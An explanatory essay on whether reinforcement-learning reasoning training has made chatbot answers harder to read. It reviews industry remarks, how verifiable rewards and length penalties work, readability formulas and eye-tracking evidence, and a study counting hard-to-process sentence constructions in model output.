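# Does reasoning training make language models' answers harder to read?

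## The claim, and how models are trained to reason

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text a piece at a time. Since late 2024, the companies that build them have put growing effort into reasoning training. This further training, mostly by reinforcement learning, rewards a model for solving problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics, code and science. The models have become far better at such problems, but many users think the models' writing has become harder to read. In January 2026, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said much the same about his own product.

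At a town hall for developers on Monday 26 January, someone raised feedback from users who found the writing of GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's latest model, "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," replied Sam Altman, the chief executive, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Altman said OpenAI had put most of its effort into making GPT-5.2 good at reasoning, coding and engineering, and he thought that was a sound decision. But he said the company had "limited bandwidth", and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another". OpenAI had also presented the two models differently at launch, describing GPT-4.5 as more natural to talk to and useful for improving writing, and GPT-5.2 as a model for spreadsheets, presentations and code.

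By the autumn the complaint had reached investors. Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds young companies, publishes *Requests for Startups*, a list of businesses it would like people to start. In the winter 2027 list, under the heading "LLMs That Write Well", Jared Friedman wrote that models had got worse at writing as they got better at coding and mathematics. He called this "a structural issue" and wrote that the training rewards that make a model good at code "actively flatten voice and style". The entry is undated, but Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, quoted it in full on 16 November.

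In June the blog slhck.info (2026) described "Claudish", the odd style of Anthropic's Claude models, as almost like the model's private reasoning spilling over into the conversation. A software engineer wrote in Normcore Tech's *Write for people* (2026) that they could no longer parse the titles and descriptions of proposed code changes because machines now write so many of them.

### From predicting text to solving problems

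A developer starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of human writing. Each poor guess leads to a small adjustment of the numbers inside the model. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text in the manner of the people who wrote it. Pretraining doesn't reward clarity directly. But as Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) point out in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, people mostly write to be understood, so a model that imitates them should pick up the habits that make their sentences easy to follow.

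A base model makes a poor assistant, since it may continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and then usually apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a request to explain opportunity cost in economics. The request has no answer key, so scoring a reply means judging its clarity, accuracy, completeness and helpfulness. Clarity therefore affects the reward, but it is mixed with other qualities and depends on the raters' taste. For example, early RLHF systems drifted towards longer answers because raters slightly preferred them.

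Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual form of reasoning training, rewards answers based on an automatic check instead of human preferences. The model produces many answers to many problems, a program tests each result, and the training algorithm makes the successful answers more likely. This repeats, sometimes for hundreds or thousands of passes over the same problems. Lambert names OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) as the first models to succeed with this at scale, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

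These models also write notes before they answer. Lambert gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish. An ordinary DeepSeek model responds with just the poem. R1 first writes several paragraphs of notes, which try out images of gilded bowls, list verbs for how a fish moves and include a reminder to check the rhythm. The notes are the reasoning trace, which companies often hide or summarise, and the poem is the final answer, the part addressed to the user. On a hard problem the trace can run to thousands of tokens. The same model writes both the trace and the answer, so the suspicion raised on slhck.info that the style of the notes carries over into the answers is at least reasonable.

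None of these stages has replaced the ones before it, but their proportions have changed. Lambert notes that reasoning models still go through a large amount of RLHF, so human preferences continue to shape them. In 2016, the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Lambert's view is that reinforcement learning now plays a much larger part.

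### What the reward depends on

Lambert's worked example of RLVR is a school problem: what is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20? The primes are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, and they add up to 77. By convention the model puts its result in a box, a short piece of code pulls out whatever the box contains, and the rule is

reward = 1 if the boxed number is 77, and 0 otherwise.

Now imagine five responses that a model might produce during training.

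| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Lists the eight primes, adds them one at a time, boxes 77 | 1 |
| Boxes 77 and gives no working | 1 |
| Gives fragments in a shorthand nobody else could follow, boxes 77 | 1 |
| Wrongly counts 9 as a prime, forgets 2 and 7, boxes 77 | 1 |
| Explains every step beautifully but counts 1 as a prime, boxes 78 | 0 |

A teacher would rank these differently. The fourth response contains three mistakes that happen to cancel out, and the fifth, with its single common mistake, might be the easiest to learn from. Training on programming problems works the same way. The developer runs the code against a set of tests, and a tangled function that passes them all gets the same reward as a tidy one.

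In the table, the lucid solution and the muddled one both earn 1, so the reward pushes the model towards neither, and its style can drift. It will drift in a particular direction only if some way of writing tends to go along with correct results, because training strengthens whatever does. Private shorthand might spread because it helps a model get its sums right, but so might careful exposition. The reward rule alone therefore doesn't determine which style spreads, or whether RLVR makes writing worse.

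The incentive changes if the developer adds a length penalty, a deduction from the reward for every token the model writes. If the deduction is 0.001 per token, a worked solution of 90 tokens earns 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, while a 10-token response with only the boxed answer, 77, earns 0.99. The formula still doesn't measure clarity, but training now favors leaving out the explanation. Developers have an obvious reason to add such a penalty, since every token takes computing time and costs money.

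### The complaint as an argument

Put as an argument, the complaint has three premises:

1. Recent answers are harder to read than they used to be.
2. Reasoning training is the cause.
3. The loss is the price of accuracy, so that anyone who wants the better mathematics has to put up with the worse prose.

Each premise needs its own evidence, though people tend to assert them all together. A reader can accept the first two and reject the last.

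The complaints show that some readers are unhappy with models' answers, but for different reasons. The users whose feedback reached Altman called the writing hard to read. Friedman said that current models sound "more robotic", which is a remark about voice, and a robotic text can be very easy to read. In *Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, Nathan Lambert, the textbook's author, observes that good writing often takes longer to process and that most ChatGPT users just want to take in the information quickly. So a model could lose its voice and become more readable. Measurements are more useful here than impressions. Clark and colleagues found that nine recent models overuse constructions known to slow readers down.

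The causal premise is harder to establish from the outside, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 differ in far more than the amount of reasoning training they received. According to Interconnects, GPT-4.5 was only lightly fine-tuned and was too slow to make economic sense, so its better prose might be partly due to how expensive the model was or to the light fine-tuning. GPT-5.2 also changed while people were judging it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company shortened the model's standard thinking time on 10 January 2026. On 22 January, four days before the town hall, it changed the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, the version meant for immediate answers. It did this through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message, which can change how a model writes without retraining. A user who disliked the prose that week could have been reacting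 to the training, the settings or the instructions.

### Three meanings of "trade-off"

The premise that models lose readability in exchange for better reasoning depends on the word "trade-off", which Search Engine Journal used to describe the episode but Altman does not use in the quoted remarks. The word can mean at least three things, and these have very different consequences for anyone hoping for clearer answers.

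The claim can mean that accuracy and clarity themselves conflict. On this reading, whatever makes a model more accurate also makes its writing less clear, however much money or care a developer puts in. The developer could only choose how much of one to give up for the other.

It can also mean that developers neglect writing. A company has limited researchers, computing power and time before launch. If it puts most of these into mathematics and code, less is left for writing. The goals compete for the company's resources but do not conflict inside the model, so a developer who put more work into writing could improve it without making the mathematics worse.

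Or the loss may be a side effect of some other pressure that happens to accompany reasoning training. The length penalty is the most obvious candidate. If brevity is damaging the prose, then neither correct answers nor a lack of effort is the cause, and the remedy is to relax the penalty or apply it only to the reasoning trace, which the user need not read.

Altman's explanation is neglect, since "limited bandwidth" describes a company short of staff. He also said he hoped future versions in the GPT-5 series would write much better than GPT-4.5, and that even models built for coding should "write well, too", which suggests he doesn't think the two goals conflict. As chief executive, though, he has good reason to describe a fault as fixable. Wilkins read the same words more pessimistically, asking in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* whether skill in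 one domain would start to come at the expense of a wider range of abilities.

Friedman's wording suggests that coding skill and style conflict. If the rewards for good code "actively flatten" style, then the training that produces the skill also damages the style, and more of it would do more damage. This claim is much stronger than the prime-number example can support, since the reward there did not depend on style. The entry, a few sentences advertising a business opportunity, offers no evidence for it. Halfway through, Friedman also shifts from conflict to neglect, predicting that the big laboratories, if forced to choose, will always pick coding over style. That prediction is about what companies want, and it would hold whether or not the goals conflict.

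The Interconnects essay contains the same mixture, and it deserves more weight because Lambert has spent years training these models. Much of it describes neglect: style is not a leading objective, and it is hard to measure, so developers tend not to optimise it. Yet Lambert also writes that no company is ready to sacrifice mathematics and coding for slightly better prose, which assumes that better prose would require that sacrifice. Lambert thinks a great writing model is possible, but that developers would have to rebuild all the training that follows pretraining. Lambert does not say whether the rebuilt model would be any worse at mathematics.

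Clark and colleagues are the main proponents of the side-effect reading. They suggest that models learn to compress information because they must work within a limited amount of text, and that RLVR removes the human raters who would otherwise have penalised the result. This account is hard to reconcile with the fact that reasoning training by itself usually makes models write more. Lambert describes longer responses as the default outcome. The pressure towards brevity must therefore come from somewhere else, such as a penalty the developer adds or the cost of long contexts. Companies clearly want brevity. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of its November 2026 models, promises "better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens". But output tokens ordinarily include the reasoning trace, so the saving may come largely from text that users never see.

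### What would tell them apart

On 10 February 2026, two weeks after the town hall, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to give clearer answers to how-to questions, with the most important information first. On 28 May it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant was now "easier to read", with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy responses. We would expect quick fixes like these if the problem came from neglect, but they are weak evidence. OpenAI's notes describe its own updates and give no accuracy figures from before and after, and the Instant versions are built for speed rather than long reasoning.

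In June 2025 OpenAI released o3-pro, which uses the same underlying model as o3 but thinks for longer before answering. OpenAI reported that expert reviewers rated o3-pro higher than o3 for clarity as well as accuracy, so longer thinking can go together with clearer answers. The comparison provides little evidence about whether more reasoning training can do the same, because both versions use the same underlying model.

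The passage of time counts against neglect as the explanation. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that when Altman announced GPT-6.2 in November, ten months after the town hall, he wrote that OpenAI still had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and would give this priority in coming releases. The phrase covers more than prose, and Mowshowitz's complaint is mostly that the model misjudges what its users want. Still, OpenAI's repeated promises suggest that it either keeps putting the problem off or is finding it harder than it expected.

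Controlled experiments could give better evidence. The most direct one trains one copy of a model only for correct answers and another for both correct answers and clear writing, then compares their accuracy and clarity. If the two goals conflict, the second copy will be less accurate however well researchers design the reward for clarity. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. If clarity was merely neglected in training, the second copy will write more clearly and solve just as many problems. To test whether unclear writing is a side effect of another training pressure, such as a length penalty, researchers would keep the reward for correctness the same and train some copies with the penalty and some without. If the writing gets worse only with the penalty, the pressure to be brief is the cause.

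Neglect and conflict may both play a part. A developer who has ignored writing quality can probably make the first improvements without losing accuracy, then find that further ones reduce accuracy. In that case, neglect explains why the prose is hard to read now, but the conflict between clarity and accuracy limits how much it can improve. The amount of accuracy lost and the amount of clarity gained therefore matter as much as whether any accuracy is lost at all.

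Such experiments need access to a model during its training, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots do not give to outsiders. Clark and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to identifying the cause in the most advanced models, and they had to use proxies. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by studying models with open training records. Lambert points to Olmo 3 Think, whose developers released saved copies of the model and the training data from every stage, so anyone can compare its writing before and after reasoning training.

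## What makes an answer clear, and how clarity is measured

Researchers have to decide what to measure when they compare a model's writing before and after reasoning training. "Clear" covers at least four qualities, and a model could get worse at one while improving at another.

Readability is how easily a reader can process the sentences of a text, whatever their content. Legibility is how well a reader can follow a solution and tell whether it is correct. Comprehension is what the reader has understood from the text, which a test or task can show. Fit to the audience is how well an answer matches what a particular reader already knows and wants to know.

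### Where the four come apart

Suppose a pupil asks why two odd numbers always add up to an even one, and a model replies, "(2a + 1) + (2b + 1); factor out the 2." The proof is correct and very short, but the pupil has to work out that every odd number is twice a whole number plus one, that a and b stand for whole numbers, and that the total, 2(a + b + 1), must therefore be even. The answer contains hardly any prose, yet it isn't legible, because the pupil has to rebuild the argument before checking it.

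Readers can also miss the information they need in a long answer, even when every sentence is readable. Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. The reply is eight paragraphs in plain words about headaches and painkillers, and the warning against combining the two drugs comes in the seventh. A patient who stops after the third paragraph may take the ibuprofen. Duffy and U'Ren (1982), in *The Role of Word Difficulty and Sentence Length in Text Comprehension*, a report for the US Navy, called this a matter of access, meaning that readers have to find the information before its wording can help them.

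A clear argument can also be wrong. In the earlier prime-number example, one response explained every step but counted 1 as a prime and got 78. That response is legible because anyone who knows that 1 is not a prime can find the mistake. The statement "The primes below 20 add up to 78" is just as readable but gives no steps to check.

Any measure of clarity has to specify a reader, because the clearest wording for one reader may not be the clearest for another. Suppose a kidney patient asks what their latest results mean, and the answer is "eGFR 52, stable since March, no proteinuria, continue ramipril." A doctor would understand that the kidneys are filtering less than they should but are not getting worse, and that the patient should stay on the same tablets. The patient may not even be able to tell whether the news is good. Explaining each term would help the patient but waste the doctor's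 time.

Readability researchers also define their term in different ways. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025), the older formulas treat a text as readable if it suits someone with a given number of years of schooling. Researchers who work on plain-language summaries of science instead want an adult without expertise to understand the gist. Short words and sentences may be enough to meet the first definition, but the second also depends on whether the text explains its terms and how much background it assumes.

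Ordinary readers seem to consider both how a text is written and what its reader already knows. In *Readability Reconsidered*, Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025) studied 90 answers that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had written to "why" questions. Raters had sorted the answers into elementary school, high school and graduate level and given their reasons. They mentioned wording in 72 of the 90 cases, with remarks such as "Words like adherence are too advanced for elementary school", and sentence structure in 34. In 28 cases they appealed to the curriculum, for instance by saying that students would meet the concept in undergraduate chemistry. Such judgments depend on what a reader already knows, so splitting sentences would not change them.

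### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

Most researchers who need a readability score still use a formula. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched for peer-reviewed papers from 2025 that measured readability automatically. They found 337 that used formulas and five that asked a language model for a rating.

The Flesch-Kincaid grade, probably the best known of these formulas, comes from the US Navy, whose manuals were too hard for many of the people who had to use them. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, took 18 passages from training manuals, deleted every fifth word and asked 531 enlisted personnel to fill in the gaps. They also gave everyone a standard reading test. A passage counted as, say, ninth-grade material if half the people who read at ninth-grade level could fill in at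 least 35 percent of its gaps. The researchers then looked for the combination of sentence length and word length that best predicted these grades, and arrived at

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

The result is a US school grade, so a score of 8 means that an eighth-grader, aged 13 or 14, should manage the text.

Here is an answer to the question of why ice floats:

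> Ice floats because water expands when it freezes. The molecules settle into an open pattern that takes up more space, so a piece of ice weighs less than the same volume of liquid water.

It has 34 words, 2 sentences and 47 syllables, which makes 17 words per sentence and 1.38 syllables per word. The grade is 6.63 + 16.31 − 15.59 = 7.35. Now take a second answer with much the same content:

> Cold sets the bonds. The cage eats space. Its mass stays flat, so the block rides the melt.

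This one has 18 words, 3 sentences and 18 syllables, so its grade is 2.34 + 11.8 − 15.59 = −1.45. According to the formula, a child too young for school could read it. A chemist could probably work out that bonds between water molecules hold them in an open, cage-like arrangement, so the same mass fills a larger volume and the ice floats on the liquid. A pupil who did not already know this would not understand what the cage was or how it could eat anything. The score does not reflect this problem because the formula uses only the numbers of words, sentences and syllables. Reversing the order of the 18 words, with the full stops left in place, would not change the score.

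The score is also easy to manipulate. If we put a full stop after "more space" in the first answer and begin a new sentence with "So", its grade drops from 7.35 to 5.14, although every word is the same. Kincaid and colleagues noted that a writer can manipulate the score by cutting sentences in two.

They also cautioned that readability formulas are accurate only to within one grade. Their own formula appears to be less accurate than that, since it came within one grade of the measured level for only five of the 18 passages they used to derive it. A passage on the construction of fibre rope tested at grade 16.1, but the formula gave 11.8. One on when to salute tested at 5.8, but the formula gave 9.3, presumably because the recruits already knew how saluting worked.

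### Lower grades without better understanding

A readability formula can predict which texts people find hard without measuring what makes them hard. Duffy and U'Ren suggested that a conscientious writer uses simple words and sentences but also organises the material well and gives examples. If so, short words would be common in easy texts without being the main reason they are easy, and a writer who only shortened the words would lower the text's grade-level score without helping readers.

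To test this, they rewrote eight passages from a standard reading test. Simpler vocabulary lowered the average reading grade level from 11.3 to 9.6, simpler sentences lowered it to 7.7, and both together lowered it to 5.5. Navy recruits then read the versions in five experiments, which varied the time allowed, the type of test and the recruits' reading skill. The rewriting had no practical effect on how much they understood, except among weaker readers who saw the questions only after the text was taken away. Those readers gained only from the simpler vocabulary, which had lowered the grade level least.

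One objection is that readability hardly matters to people who are motivated, know the subject or have plenty of time. George Klare, a readability researcher, had used this argument to explain similar earlier failures. Duffy and U'Ren therefore chose recruits with little motivation, and topics unfamiliar to them, to give the simpler texts the best possible chance. Given their result, if a chatbot rewrites an answer to score five grade levels lower, we still don't know whether anyone understands it better.

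### How well scores agree with human judgements

Researchers can check a measure against people's judgements of the same texts. They usually report a correlation, which is 1 if the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Cachola and colleagues compared eight readability formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, which were rated for reading ease from 1 to 5. The Flesch-Kincaid grade had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, so it accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation in them. The best formula was Dale-Chall, which is based partly on how many words fall outside a list of familiar ones, with a correlation of 0.37. Five language models that also rated the summaries did better than every formula, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56.

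Flesch-Kincaid grade levels can misjudge how hard a text is to read. A medical abstract about measuring "GCDC" in patients with jaundice, full of unexplained abbreviations, scored grade 10. A summary for children about artificial leaves that generate electricity in the wind scored above grade 16, probably because of long but familiar words like "electricity". Across ten collections of summaries, Flesch-Kincaid ranked computer science abstracts as the second most readable, behind only a collection for children, while the language model Llama 3.3 ranked them last.

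Belem and colleagues compared 23 measures on five collections of English texts and found something similar, with language models' ratings near the top on all five. Their results for GPT-4's answers are the most relevant to chatbots. Word count agreed with people's judgements of those answers better than the Flesch grade did (0.46 against 0.37), because people tended to place longer answers at a higher level. The best language-model rating reached 0.53, only a little better than word count.

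Other studies find less of an advantage for language models. Grossman and Chen tested ten open models on 14 collections in six languages. When they simply asked a model for a score, as earlier researchers had done, it beat the best formula on only six of the 14, and the averages were nearly identical. They raised the average to 0.74 by giving the model the scale human raters had used, averaging over its likely scores, and combining the result with a formula.

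*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) also reports mixed results. The best set-up, a small reasoning model given one example of each level, did better than the formulas on Slovene schoolbooks and on WeeBit, a collection of English texts for ages 7 to 16. But it did worse than average sentence length on Newsela, a collection of news articles in versions for different school grades.

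| Texts | Formula or count | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Science summaries (Cachola and colleagues) | 0.16 (Flesch-Kincaid) | 0.56 |
| GPT-4's answers to "why" questions (Belem and colleagues) | 0.37 (Flesch grade) | 0.53 |
| Medical sentences (Grossman and Chen) | 0.47 (best formula) | 0.74 |
| Average of 14 collections (Grossman and Chen) | 0.60 (best formula) | 0.60 |
| News rewritten for school grades (Thieffry and Martinc) | 0.95 (sentence length) | 0.79 |
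| Texts for ages 7 to 16 (Thieffry and Martinc) | 0.65 (sentence length) | 0.72 |

The figures can be compared across each row but not down the columns, because the studies used different kinds of correlation and the average of 14 collections includes some scored by accuracy. Newsela's editors shorten sentences when they rewrite an article for younger readers, so the 0.95 for sentence length largely reflects that editing. On another collection of rewritten articles, sentence length reached only about 0.6.

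The science summaries and medical sentences are probably the nearest comparison to a chatbot's answer read by a non-expert adult, and the language models clearly perform best on them. Still, a correlation of 0.56 leaves more than two-thirds of the variation in people's ratings unexplained. Belem and colleagues found that, with one prompt, the model marked texts down for containing numbers or names like "The Barber of Seville". The models' ratings can also be unstable. Thieffry and Martinc ran their best set-up twice on the same 567 texts, with different hardware and settings, and it assigned a different level to 23 percent of them.

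In the same study, reasoning models rated texts more accurately when they could reason first, but asking ordinary models to explain themselves before answering barely improved their ratings. Models with reasoning training may therefore be fairly good at judging readability, even if that training makes their own answers harder to read.

### Watching people read

Readers rate a text after they finish it, when they may not remember which parts took effort. Eye-tracking records that effort as they read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 638 adults, 360 of them native English speakers, reading Guardian articles. Each person read some paragraphs in the original and others in a version that language teachers had simplified. Native speakers spent about 12 milliseconds less per word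 on the simplified version, and the others spent about 32 milliseconds less.

The researchers then tested whether readability scores could predict which paragraphs gained most from simplification. They compared two versions of the same paragraph, so a difference in topic could not explain the result. Readability formulas predicted the gains poorly, as did two commercial systems from education and six language models, including GPT-5. Many of the correlations were indistinguishable from zero.

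Simple properties of the words did better, and the best predictor overall was surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is in its context:

surprisal = −log₂ (probability of the word, given the words before it).

A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. In the Guardian articles, simplification lowered the average surprisal from 5.01 bits to 4.77. In the answer about ice, "eats" is very unlikely to follow "the cage", so surprisal might detect a problem that the Flesch-Kincaid grade missed. The probabilities come from a language model, and the main analysis used a very small one. Across 32 models, surprisal from those that were worse at predicting text generally matched human reading better. A powerful model may predict the next word so well that it assigns low surprisal to words a person would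 find difficult.

Clark and colleagues count sentence features that reading experiments have linked to extra effort. For example, unpredictable word sequences slow readers down, and so does a long gap between grammatically related words, because readers have to keep the earlier word in mind. The eye-tracking results support the use of predictability. They offer less support for grammatical distance, since a measure based on it was not significantly related to reading ease in most of the tests. That might be because newspaper prose has few tangled sentences. Counting these features measures only readability, so an answer can get a perfect score even if it is wrong or makes its main point late.

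A count of technical terms matches readers' judgements more closely, and wording was the reason people gave most often for those judgements. But the count doesn't show whether the writer explained the terms. One of the science summaries mentioned "acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS)" and immediately explained that this was a very serious lung disease. Readers gave the summary 4.05 out of 5, while Dale-Chall, which uses a list of familiar words, put it at the level of a college graduate. A hard text can just as easily be rated as easy, because some technical terms, such as "cage", "block" and "melt", are also everyday words.

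### Testing the reader

To measure legibility, researchers can show people a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions, allow a short time for each (45 seconds in one experiment) and ask which are correct. With more time, a capable reader could ignore the text and solve the problem alone. If all the solutions were correct, someone who accepted every one would get full marks. The result depends heavily on who does the checking, because mathematics graduates may spot errors that a school pupil might miss. A person can also find the one faulty line in a solution without understanding the rest.

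Comprehension tests come closest to measuring what a non-expert reader wants from an answer, but Gruteke Klein and colleagues point out that the scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and that a handful of questions can't cover everything a reader might have understood. People can also make up for bad writing by working harder. In several studies, native speakers scored almost the same on texts that differed substantially in reading ease. So equal scores do not show that two answers were equally easy to read. This may partly explain why the Navy recruits did no better with simpler passages, although they showed no practical benefit whether they had more time or less.

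Test conditions also affect the results. Simpler vocabulary helped the weaker readers in the Navy experiments where recruits had to answer from memory. Someone using a chatbot usually still has the answer on the screen, but a patient who reads about a drug in the evening and takes it the next morning may rely on memory.

Testing text on readers is also slow and expensive. In 1982 the Navy was adding or revising about 400,000 pages of technical manuals a year, and Duffy and U'Ren thought it impractical to test them all on personnel. Formulas were appealing partly because they avoided this testing. A company whose chatbot writes millions of answers a day has even more reason to score them with a program.

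## Whether recent models write sentences that are harder to process

Researchers can test part of the first premise, that recent answers are harder to read, by counting constructions known to slow people down, without recruiting readers. In the first experiment of their October 2026 paper, Clark and colleagues counted six kinds of these constructions in text from 14 models and compared the counts with those in human writing and in paraphrases of the models' own sentences.

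### Six constructions that slow readers down

Suppose someone asks a model why their baking went wrong. Each of these invented sentences contains one of the six constructions.

| Construction | In the answer | Plainer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | Check your yeast margin. | Check how long your yeast will keep. |
| Long dependency | The loaf on the shelf beside the open kitchen window collapsed. | The loaf collapsed. It was on the shelf beside the open kitchen window. |
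| Object relative clause without "that" | The flour the baker chose was stale. | The flour that the baker chose was stale. |
| Stacked nouns | The glass cake dish lid cracked. | The glass lid of the cake dish cracked. |
| Noun used as a verb | Towel the dough for an hour. | Cover the dough with a towel for an hour. |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that expects a living one | A cold kitchen punishes haste. | In a cold kitchen, bread needs longer to rise. |

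Rare word pairs are hard to process because people predict the next word as they read. Oh and Linzen (2026) note that we read predictable words faster and that our brains respond to them with less activity. Hardly anyone has seen "margin" follow "yeast", so the word surprises readers, who then have to guess what a yeast margin is. In one coding session, Claude Opus 5 used the phrasing "verified red" four times to describe tests, apparently meaning that they failed on the old code. Clark and colleagues counted how many neighbouring word pairs in every 1,000 never occur in a large reference collection of human text. They also measured how hard each word is to predict from the two before it, which is a simple form of surprisal.

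A dependency is a grammatical link between two words, such as a subject and its verb. In the table's first version, "loaf" and "collapsed" are nine words apart, so the reader has to remember the subject until they reach the verb. In the plainer version, the two words are next to each other.

In an object relative clause, such as "the flour the baker chose", the noun being described is the object of the clause's verb. The reader meets two nouns before learning the role of either. Without "that" to signal the start of a clause, "the flour the baker" could be the beginning of a list. Stacked nouns cause similar difficulty. In "the glass cake dish lid", either the lid or the dish could be made of glass, and the reader learns only at the last word that the phrase is about a lid. Clark and colleagues counted stacks of three nouns or more.

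Readers first take "towel" for a noun, then have to reinterpret it as a verb and work out which action it describes, since to towel something usually means to dry it. English has many established verbs of this kind, such as "bottle", but improvised ones cause difficulty. "Punishes" normally follows a person or an institution, and readers use that expectation to work out a sentence's structure. When the subject is a kitchen, they have to work out what the metaphor means literally about the bread. Without a helpful context, such mismatches can produce a pattern of brain activity that researchers associate with reanalysing a sentence.

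The plainer wording is longer in every row. Clark and colleagues chose these constructions partly for that reason, because they suspected that pressure to use fewer words caused the models' style.

### How the count worked

Nine of the 14 models were at or near the frontier in September 2026: four Claude models from Anthropic, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models, two from Meta's Llama 3.1 family and three from the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 family.

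The models wrote in three settings. For chat, 12 of them each held ten casual conversations on subjects such as learning the guitar at 40 or why the sky turns red at sunset, with another Claude model playing the user. The 120 conversations contained 1,428 replies. For coding, the nine large models each searched five real software projects for bugs and discussed the fixes with a simulated owner, in 45 sessions. The researchers removed the code and analysed only the last message of each turn, the part a person would read. For essays, all 14 models wrote ten responses to each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

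Clark and colleagues compared the models' chat responses with film and television subtitles, their coding responses with posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and their essays with 2,934 highly rated essays by American school students.

Such comparisons can mislead, because a model might use unusual words only when its subject requires them. The researchers therefore used a translation program to translate every sentence into Japanese and back, which should keep the meaning but replace the wording. If "Towel the dough for an hour" came back as "Cover the dough with a towel for an hour", the model evidently could have made the same point more plainly. So if a construction is rarer in the sentences that come back, the model probably chose it over an available alternative.

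They also adjusted for sentence length, since long sentences have room for long dependencies. They grouped sentences by length and calculated what each model's average dependency distance would be if it wrote the same mix of sentence lengths as Wikipedia. They left out sentences of more than 30 words, which include some of those most likely to strain a reader's memory.

### What they found

The nine large models used most of the six constructions more than the translated versions of their own sentences did. The results were less uniform when the models were compared with human writing.

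| Construction | Compared with the round-trip version | Compared with human text |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pairs | More in all three settings, for almost all models | More for all nine |
| Inanimate subjects | Mostly more | More for all nine |
| Nouns used as verbs | Mostly more | No general excess reported |
| Object relatives without "that" | Mostly more | More for most models in conversation |
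| Long dependencies | More in chat and coding | More for most models in conversation |
| Stacked nouns | More in chat and coding | More for most models in conversation |

The models used object relatives with "that" less often than the translations did, so they seem to be leaving out an optional word rather than simply favouring a difficult kind of clause.

Many of the sentences Clark and colleagues quote are easy to read. They count "the job you hate", written by Kimi K2.5, as an object relative without "that". When GLM-5 wrote that a process "mirrors" real challenges, they counted "mirrors" as a noun used as a verb. They acknowledge that familiar kinds of object relatives are easier to process, but their count gives "the job you hate" the same weight as a clause that makes a reader stop.

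The effects were weaker in the essays. Translation changed rare word pairs and nouns used as verbs less than it did in chat and coding. Dependencies stayed the same length or became slightly longer, and the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models. Clark and colleagues suggest that the style may develop over a long exchange, since an essay answers one prompt while a conversation runs for a dozen turns. But the chat models, unlike the essay writers, were also told to be "natural, and engaged", which might have encouraged livelier phrasing. Comparing the first reply in each conversation with the last would help separate the two explanations, but the reported figures pool all the replies. Someone who asks a chatbot one question and reads one answer may be closer to the essay setting than to the others.

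### How much the comparisons can bear

The clearest finding is that all nine models use more rare word pairs and inanimate subjects than people do, but it rests on the essays alone. In chat and coding, the human texts were the reference for deciding which word pairs were rare, so they could not be scored themselves, and Clark and colleagues did not count inanimate subjects in them. The people in this comparison were therefore students in grades 6 to 12, roughly 11 to 18 years old. A professional essayist might use as many unusual word pairs as the models. The models scored higher than the students even though the students' spelling mistakes were left in place, which should have raised the students' score because a misspelt word creates word pairs that the reference collection lacks.

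The conversational comparisons are less closely matched, because film characters talk to each other while a chatbot writes explanations. For example, Opus 5 used the noun stack "brokerage money market funds" in a conversation about where to keep savings. Screenwriters seldom need such a phrase, but a human financial adviser would probably use it too.

Round-trip translation avoids this problem but introduces another. Translation programs tend to use common wording, so almost any text should contain fewer rare word pairs after passing through one. A fall in rare pairs therefore does not by itself show that the original was odd. Clark and colleagues treat the tendency toward common wording as an advantage because it removes a writer's stylistic habits. Putting the students' essays through the same program would have shown how much human writing changes, but they report no such test.

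Translating the texts into Japanese and back may also change how often particular constructions appear. Japanese has no equivalent of the "that" in "the flour that the baker chose", so the program must either add one or leave it out when translating back into English. Japanese also uses inanimate subjects with active verbs less freely than English does, so the round trip may remove them from anyone's prose. The researchers repeated the procedure with Russian and with a second translation program, but for that check they report how long the texts became, not how often each construction appeared.

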